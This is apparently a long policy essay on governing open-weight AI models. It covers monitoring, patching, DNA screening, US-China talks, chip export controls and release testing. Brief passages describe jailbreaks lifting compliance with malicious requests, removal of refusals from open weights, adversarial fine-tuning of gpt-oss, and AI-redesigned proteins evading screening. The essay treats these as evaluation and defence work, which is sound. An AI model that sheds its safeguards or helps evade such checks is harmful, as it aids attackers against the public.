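A government can't take back a model once it is public, but it can make attacks harder to carry out. It can help defenders repair software, get suppliers to check orders for dangerous DNA, pass on warnings and prosecute offenders. American agencies and companies were doing all of these to some extent in 2026. These measures have a reasonable chance of keeping up with cyberattacks if hospitals and other slow organisations install fixes faster. Defences against engineered viruses have more gaps, and a single failure could be irreparable.

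### Restriction or monitoring

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, weighs restricting open-weight models against building the capacity to monitor and respond to them. President Biden ordered the study in October 2023, and NTIA received 332 public comments before publishing it.

NTIA's chapter *Policy Approaches* compares restricting open models, monitoring them, and leaving developers alone. Restriction might keep dangerous tools from terrorists and hostile states, but it would slow safety research, could drive developers to more permissive countries, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing models. Monitoring would let officials deal with particular risks while everyone else kept the benefits of open models. But it would be expensive for the government and burden small companies with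 paperwork, and NTIA admitted that, done badly, it could spend money without reducing risk much. NTIA still preferred monitoring to the other two options.

NTIA's *Recommendations* describes a cycle in which the government collects evidence, evaluates it and acts. To collect evidence, agencies test models, fund research and, where appropriate, compel audits. They also keep a list of risks, each with an early-warning indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. For attacks on hospitals, for example, the indicator could be how often the best closed model completes a simulated network attack, because open models usually reach the same capabilities later. If the closed model succeeded in five of ten attempts, officials would consider emergency money for hospital security.

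Officials then compare the indicators with the thresholds and estimate the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the open-weight lag. If the risk clearly outweighs the benefit, they can restrict access to weights or intervene elsewhere, for instance by controlling the materials needed to make a weapon.

NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in this plan, writing that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that the evidence for a restriction might come too late. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. That is a good objection to waiting for victims, but a weaker one to thresholds based on closed models, which can give a few months' notice.

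President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but much of the evidence collection continued. CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best was about 67 per cent accurate. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

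The evaluation step partly exists, since CAISI estimates how far individual open models lag. The link from evaluation to action is the weakest part, because no American agency appears to have published thresholds that would trigger specific responses. CAISI could therefore find that a model had become dangerous before anyone had agreed what to do about it.

### Finding and patching software flaws

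To patch software, someone finds a flaw, a person checks that it is real, the maintainer writes a fix, and users install it. The fix protects no one until it is installed. AI companies can help find flaws by giving trusted defenders a powerful model before criminals have an equivalent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order federal civilian agencies to install a fix, but it can't order a private hospital to do so.

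Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known early-access programme. From April 2026 it gave access to Claude Mythos, the company's strongest line of models for cyber work, to organisations that secure critical software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. That month the company opened a wider programme with three levels of access. Anthropic and the US government together vet members of the least restricted level, which is for organisations that test systems such as power grids.

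VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found far fewer fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the partners' 129,000 flaws. In early November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some findings were also wrong or redundant. Anthropic had marked about 1,654 as duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

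The true number of fixes is probably higher than 217, because VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, and a flaw often gets its entry around the time a fix is ready. But even ten times as many fixes would cover less than 6 per cent of the findings. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check the reports, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

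IBM and Red Hat are trying to speed up the later steps. Their Lightwell programme fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java code, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). The programme adapts each fix to the older version a customer still runs. This removes a common reason for delay, because the customer doesn't have to upgrade everything first. But the companies didn't disclose which code was affected or how severe the flaws were, and people outside the programme have to wait for a public fix.

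The main gap is therefore between finding a flaw and installing the fix. A government could narrow it by paying for people to check reports and for technicians in hospitals. Giving defenders a better model for finding flaws would do less, because they already have more findings than they can handle.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can email a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that the company screens the order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking the customer, then fills, delays or refuses it. The smallpox genome is already public, so someone could copy part of it into an order form, but screening should catch the match. Screening stops the harm before the material leaves the company, regardless of which AI model the customer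 used, if any.

DNA companies screen orders, the White House sets policy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on standards. For years, American screening was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government announced a policy under which federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so they will not apply in full until October 2027.

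Screening software can be fooled, but companies can also fix it quickly. In a study published in October 2025, researchers used AI to redesign the sequences of harmful proteins, and some of the new versions got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that these versions would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the study came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. There seems to be no public evidence on how many attackers screening has stopped or deterred.

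Software that screens DNA for resemblance to known threats can miss a new sequence that does the same damage. Under an American standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026, suppliers were therefore to judge sequences by what they do. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

The main gap in the November policy is its coverage. It leaves out anyone without federal money, which presumably includes most would-be terrorists. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with text that already exists, and both chambers had bills in September. The policy also leaves out desktop machines that laboratories already own. It applies only to sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, and Kevin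 Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that an attacker could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them.

China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, so some customers could order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway if they need it to sell to Americans.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target that more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even at 80 per cent, an attacker who tried three suppliers at random would have a 49 per cent chance of reaching at least one that didn't screen. A second target is that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax. An attacker who knew which ones were would need only one try.

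### Sharing incident reports

Incident reporting usually helps companies that haven't been attacked yet. A company that notices an attack tells an agency, which removes confidential details and warns others so they can block the same method. Other companies could, for example, search their own systems for the signs of intrusion that Hugging Face listed after the July break-in.

CISA is the natural American agency to receive reports of cyberattacks. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours once CISA issues detailed rules, but the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for them. Since January 2026, California has required developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. No released Chinese model had reached that threshold by October.

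Congress may go further. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting, and that a group of business leaders wanted it to be mandatory. More than two dozen House members have also formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

Competition law may discourage companies from warning one another about threats. The Manhattan Institute notes that leading AI companies have asked Congress for an exemption so they can cooperate on security. A narrow exemption for technical warnings would make sense, but a broad one could help the companies coordinate against cheaper open models.

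The biggest gap in reporting on open-weight models is that their developers can't see how people use the weights, so they have little to report. Reports have to come from victims, hosting companies and investigators, as they did when Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used Qwen.

There is no good measurement of how much harm any of this reporting prevents. A useful test would be whether attackers using the method described in a warning break into organisations that received it less often than similar organisations that didn't.

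### Prosecuting misuse

In the United States, the FBI investigates most serious computer crime and the Justice Department prosecutes it. They rarely need a law specific to AI, because breaking into a bank's computers is a crime whether the attacker or K3 wrote the code. NTIA noted in 2024 that several enforcement agencies had already said their existing powers covered new AI technology.

Prosecution usually comes after someone has been harmed. It reduces future harm by deterring people and stopping repeat offenders, so it suits fraud, extortion and sexual abuse imagery, where one person may have hundreds of victims. Courts have convicted people for AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, though nobody knows whether these convictions deter others.

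Prosecution also does not restrict lawful users. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online, but Congress passed a narrower law that requires intent or knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan use this as an example of a government narrowing its response to a new technology.

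The main gap is identifying the offender, especially one who runs a model privately. Many cybercriminals also live in countries that won't extradite them.

Biological attacks can be even harder to trace. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and investigators only later connected the deaths to a military plant upwind. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on a suspect, who died before prosecutors could charge him. American border agents lack standard procedures for identifying the suspicious biological material they seize, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

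### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the best-known case for putting this kind of defence ahead of long-term restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass casualties, but she objects to indefinite efforts to stop such models from spreading.

Toner starts with the cost of training, which rises for the best models but falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. A government worried about who leads in AI can watch a few giant computing clusters. But if it's worried about models that can help a novice make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people as the computing needed falls each year, so control would become more invasive and less effective. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors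 have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land.

She therefore treats the period before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what is coming and can prepare. Power companies could rework their security, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same aim more generally, as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread.

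Toner supports some restrictions. She wants AI companies to keep new abilities private for a while, which gives others more time to prepare before those abilities spread, and she wants better forecasts so that preparation can start sooner. A supporter of a short ban on publishing could agree with much of this. Her main disagreement is with people who want a permanent ban.

How long systems are exposed depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix them. Suppose that on 1 January a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw in hospital software, and defenders start work that day. The software maker finds and fixes the flaws, and a hospital network tests the fix and installs it on every machine, finishing nine months later on 1 October. If open models gain the same ability four to seven months after the closed model, attackers can download one starting sometime between 1 May and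 1 August, and the network is exposed for two to five months.

The exposure is the time defenders need minus the open-weight lag, or zero if they finish first.

| Time defenders need | Exposure if open models follow in 4 months | Exposure if open models follow in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 3 years | 32 months | 29 months |

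The lag Barry gives in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* would leave the network that needs nine months exposed for two to three months. If nobody told the network about the danger until 1 March, any of these figures would rise by two months. Delaying every open release by five months would remove the exposure, but only if Chinese developers delayed theirs too. Helping the network finish in four months would also remove it, without requiring agreement from anyone in Beijing.

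The example is optimistic in one respect. It assumes that attackers wait for an open model, although some will misuse a closed one earlier.

The buffer also protects people only once for each new ability. GLM-5.3 can already turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack, so there will be no lag the next time Firefox publishes one. Users will be exposed from the day an attacker finishes building the attack until they update.

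### Objections to relying on defence

Critics of this approach can argue that defence may be slower or more expensive than attack, that some harms can't be repaired, and that agencies may lack the money or authority to carry out their role. These objections are much more serious for biological threats than for cyberattacks.

Cyberattacks are cheap. A large hospital network could easily spend more on testing a single update than one of GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks cost. But a software maker writes a fix once for all its customers, and the fix works against every attacker, including the states and gangs that would evade a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free programs have long been able to find flaws at a scale no person can match, and that these programs became mainly defensive tools. They concede that earlier changes were painful, and that at one point teenagers could bring down major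 websites.

That history is most reassuring for companies with engineers. A small hospital may have nobody to run the tools or install the fixes, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. Patients may die while a hospital's systems are down, even if backups later restore its files. CISA can't order private hospitals to install fixes, so Congress would have to require or fund the work. With that support, defence could plausibly keep up with open models in most places, but otherwise the weakest organisations will probably stay exposed for months at a time.

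In biology, the time needed is longer and nobody has measured the lag well. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus takes years, the last row of the table applies, and a ban that added a few months would make little difference either. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Even the American DNA policy, which is quick by comparison, takes about 11 months to phase in. If the phase-in began when a dangerous closed model was released, and an open equivalent followed four to seven months later, the open model would arrive four to seven months before the policy took full effect.

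Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put obstacles in the way of each. Their argument is strong when the attacker is a novice, and the randomised biology trial is consistent with it. It is weaker when the attacker is a trained biologist, who already has the skill and may have the equipment. Prosecution and compensation could not make up for an epidemic, and ChinaTalk observes that a screening system could work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker found the gap.

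The government gave NIST much of the work of making the DNA policy effective but not enough money to do it, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the money would arrive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but wants more spent on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. That spending would also help in a natural pandemic, so it would be worthwhile even if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

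Kapoor and Narayanan admit that defence requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, whereas a president can act alone to restrict companies. This is a fair argument for restricting a model before its release if it could help someone make a pandemic virus. The argument no longer applies once people have downloaded the model, because the government then has to pay for the defences or go without them.

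## Can governments together keep dangerous models from being published?

The United States and China could probably delay the publication of the most dangerous models if they acted together, because their companies make nearly all of the strongest ones. They haven't agreed to do so. By late November 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither obliges a developer to keep weights private. The United States also limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. It doesn't need China's consent for this, but it does need help from countries such as Malaysia, and chip limits are better at slowing developers than at stopping them.

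### Why one publisher is enough

Suppose five developers each have a model that could help a novice make a virus, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one publishes. If one does, the others' restraint achieves very little, since anyone can download the published model. If each developer has a 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do rises to about 95 per cent. But they will face the same choice with their next models, and the chance that all five hold back through four generations is about 82 per cent.

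Honest disagreement adds to the problem. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a "unilateralist's curse," in which several people can each take the same step, each judges the danger separately, and the most optimistic one decides for everybody. A developer could publish a dangerous model in good faith because its own tests missed the danger.

Developers watch one another, so in practice their decisions about publishing are not independent. Once a rival has published, a company that holds back loses customers and prevents little harm. Developers in the same country also answer to the same government, so one order from Beijing could bind Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

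If each of the five developers still holds back 90 per cent of the time, these links can put the chance that all of them do anywhere from 0.5, if no two would ever publish in the same circumstances, to 0.9, if they always act alike. An agreement can raise that chance above 0.9 only by making each developer more likely to hold back.

Penalties are one way to deter companies from publishing dangerous models. But a company that expects to make $500 million from publishing, and would face a $2 billion fine, would still expect to gain on average if it thought the chance of having to pay was below 25 per cent. Some developers would hold back only if their rivals did, and inspections can give them evidence that the rivals are doing so.

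Governments hardly need inspectors to detect publication, because developers usually post the weights on a public site under their own names. But publication can't be undone, so inspectors would be more useful beforehand, checking that developers test their models honestly and protect the weights from thieves, who could publish them anonymously and escape the penalty.

An agreement between the United States and China would also reduce the number of separate decisions about whether to publish dangerous models. If each government could control its own developers, and each independently kept the agreement with probability 0.9, the chance that both did would be 0.81. Decisions in France, where Mistral is based, and a few other countries would still matter.

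### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Publishing a model's weights makes it available to every non-state actor with the hardware to run it. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would rule out publishing dangerous models, but neither government appears to have said so publicly.

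Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes three sentences on AI. The two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

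The American account was much the same but used the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*) but kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. More seriously, nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

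The two governments also emphasised different subjects. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

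Chinese officials talked more about global rules. A foreign ministry spokesman wanted the United Nations to have a central role. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A UN agreement could eventually bind developers in countries that a US-China deal would not cover, but it would probably take much longer to negotiate.

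It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of his remarks, does not mention a separate session of the dialogue. Neither do the other accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.

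The leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange. But it lasted only an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, so it can't have included much detail on how to test a model.

The incident channel could still become useful for open-weight models. The American and British institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. If they had found a serious danger, a working channel could have carried the warning to Beijing before the release. To act on it, someone there would have needed the authority to delay the release and a reason to believe the Americans, who had just accused Moonshot of theft. EconoTimes notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

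### MacCarthy on cooperation and leverage

Mark MacCarthy, who wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment, believes cooperation with China is feasible if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". He points out that the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and the scam centres that target Americans. According to the September list, police from both countries had also jointly solved several drug cases and caught dozens of suspects, which supports his view.

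These examples show that the two governments can cooperate while they disagree about almost everything else. They are weaker evidence that the two could agree on open-weight models, because neither country gives up anything valuable by arresting drug dealers. Open models are an important Chinese export. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Beijing would give up some of the influence that comes with those downloads if it told its best developers to stop publishing.

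MacCarthy is therefore probably right about sharing test methods and warnings, which requires little of governments. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, also thinks the countries could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Nobody has shown that such sharing would lead to limits on publication. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but AFP reported that little cooperation on AI had followed by May 2026.

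MacCarthy also proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling in the American market. This would give the US government some leverage over a company like Moonshot, which wants large hosting companies to sign contracts with it. It would matter less to a developer that earns nothing from American users such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and a Chinese company shut out of the American market would still have its users in the rest of the world.

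Chinese developers must also be able to meet the condition. If Congress excluded all Chinese models regardless of their test results, Moonshot would have no market access to lose and no reason to delay a dangerous release. The House committees' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems would weaken MacCarthy's incentive in this way, at least for government customers. A rule that admitted safe Chinese models would preserve the incentive, but the United States would first need its own safety standards.

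### Computing power

Governments can control computing power more easily than model weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. Officials can count chips and trace their owners, which they can't do with copies of a file. Limits on training also apply earlier than a ban on publishing, so they can prevent a model from being built and then leaked or published.

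*The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance in the GPU clusters that Epoch AI tracks, and China has about 15 per cent. Together, the two governments could in principle limit most large training runs, but Washington has used its advantage to limit China's training and not its own.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. As of November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200. But they could rent better chips in other countries over the internet, and the White House alleged that Moonshot had used some in Thailand.

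### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, filed a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

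Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The control also applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company. Centres that already rented out more than the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

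Under this part of the rule, a data centre can rent Chinese companies a total of up to 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) without a licence. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s.

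A stock of 760 H100s is too small to train a leading model quickly. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would need about two years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest run for a released Chinese model. But they could fine-tune smaller models, or run 23 complete copies of K3 at once.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

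### Ways around the rule

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several data centres and use them separately to test models or generate training data. It would need a licence to connect the centres for one huge training run, because the rule adds up computing power across "linked" centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share work and data as a unified whole.

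It could also hide behind a company registered elsewhere. The rule covers access through intermediaries. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers (National Law Review, 2026). If the centre won't provide this information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before it ships anything. These checks should catch an obvious subsidiary, but may miss a shell company with a false owner. Another exclusion covers computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. Someone would have to check that the chips weren't also being used to train a language model.

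Better training methods also weaken the limit. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, the 760 H100s could train a model as capable as today's largest released Chinese models in about three months, rather than the two years it would take now. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to maintain its effect, and each reduction would affect more ordinary customers.

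Distillation also reduces the computing power a developer needs, and the chip rule doesn't restrict it. Only the company selling access to the closed model can spot and block the requests used for distillation.

Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI. The release of K3 fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, since Chinese models might have been even better without them. Chinese companies are also building their own chips. Bessent thought they were probably many years behind, while Trump conceded that China would develop its own if the United States refused to sell, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

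The rule is a unilateral American measure, but enforcing it depends on other governments. American officials generally need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a data centre on its territory. When deciding on licences, BIS will consider how well each of the five added countries enforces its own export controls. If Malaysia or Brazil sees little benefit in policing Chinese customers, BIS will have to rely on paperwork from the companies that profit from those customers.

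The rule's timing may also have made cooperation harder. BIS filed it three days before Trump met Xi, and the Treasury, which helped write it, also led American work on the dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Still, the leaders discussed AI safety that week, which modestly supports MacCarthy's view that the two subjects can be kept separate.

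### The network of testing institutes

An agreement on dangerous models needs tests that every government trusts. An international network of AI safety institutes formally launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members run joint tests to find out whether they can get comparable results. Governments can't enforce a common limit if one institute judges a model dangerous and another passes it. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, languages and its tendency to make things up. Later exercises covered AI agents.

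The network can't block a release, and China doesn't belong to it. Moonshot would have been free to publish K3 whatever the British and American testers had found.

### A treaty limiting training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The ban would be very strict, since the largest runs for released Chinese models used about 20 times the limit.

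MIRI would verify compliance by tracking chips. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could count the chips and monitor how they were used. Governments would also track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to look for hidden ones.

The figure of 16 makes sense given the limit on training, because a hidden cluster of that size, running at 40 per cent of top speed, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Someone who managed to link 20 such clusters over the internet could do it in about three months, so inspectors would also have to look for groups of small sites. As training became more efficient, governments would have to lower both limits.

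The treaty would also affect open models that already exist. Running K3 as published takes 32 H100s, so anyone running it that way would have to declare their machines. But Qtum's smallest version runs on eight, which people could legally use without declaring them.

MIRI admits that the political will for its treaty doesn't yet exist. The American government wants to stay ahead of China, and a freeze would have to stop American companies too. China's objection is that a freeze would keep it in second place. Global Times made a similar complaint about three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, calling them neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

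### Missiles and biological weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked for many years because each side could see whether the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had eliminated 2,692 by June 1991. Missiles are large, and inspectors could watch their destruction, visit bases at short notice and monitor the gates of a missile factory in each country around the clock.

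Both sides also had good reason to comply. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and Soviet missiles threatened Western Europe. If either country had cheated and been caught, the other could have stopped destroying its own missiles. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew in 2019.

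The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, partly inside organisations that also did civilian research. From outside, a laboratory making a vaccine can look much like one making a weapon. The United States had little reason to cheat, since President Nixon had already given up biological weapons, partly because the country had nuclear ones. Soviet leaders thought that cheating could give them a secret advantage and that they were unlikely to get caught. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

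A large training run is relatively hard to hide, like a missile, because it needs a big building full of chips. Fine-tuning and distillation are easier to hide, like work in a biological laboratory, because they can be done on a few machines that also do ordinary work. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of enforcing a limit on the largest models but a poor chance of finding every dangerous small one.

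An agreement that only banned publishing certain models would be easier to monitor, because governments could keep the models themselves and a breach would usually be public. Its main weakness is that the first breach could do permanent damage. It would be most likely to work for models that help people make pathogens, since an epidemic could kill people in both countries and neither government needs its companies to publish such models. Models that are good at hacking are a harder case, because companies in both countries also use them for defence, and Chinese developers win customers by publishing them.

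## Should release depend on passing safety tests?

A government could require safety tests for every highly capable model and block the release of only those that fail. This would not affect most open-weight models, so it is more precise than banning them all. But while researchers can sometimes show that a model is dangerous, they can't yet show that a powerful one is safe. The government would therefore have to decide how much doubt about a model's safety to accept before allowing a release that nobody can reverse.

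If a model fails a safety test, a government could bar the developer from publishing the weights, or bar companies in its country from selling or hosting the model. The United States could impose only the second restriction on a Chinese developer's model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that second restriction for all models, open and closed, American and Chinese, with tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control.

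### Testing the modified model

Testers can reasonably judge a closed model with its safeguards on, because that is how customers will use it. But anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, so a release test for an open model has to measure what the model can do without them. The Manhattan Institute reports that in 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That difference matters to a company choosing a model for its customers, but it is much weaker evidence of what these models could do for a criminal who had retrained them.

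*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure the underlying ability of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers played the part of a well-funded attacker and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats, let it browse the web, and rewarded good answers. For hacking, they had it write and run programs in capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the modified model with other open and closed models.

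Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" danger level for both biology and hacking. Gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but not substantially more. OpenAI counted this as a pass and published the weights. But on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, according to Zhang.

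OpenAI can train leading models, so it was a more capable attacker than almost any criminal would be. Its failure to make gpt-oss very dangerous is therefore real evidence that criminals would fail too. But OpenAI also chose the danger level and decided whether the model had passed. It asked outside experts to review its method, but they had no power to stop the release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to the lack of external oversight and to comparing a model with existing ones, because that standard shifts as new models are released. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

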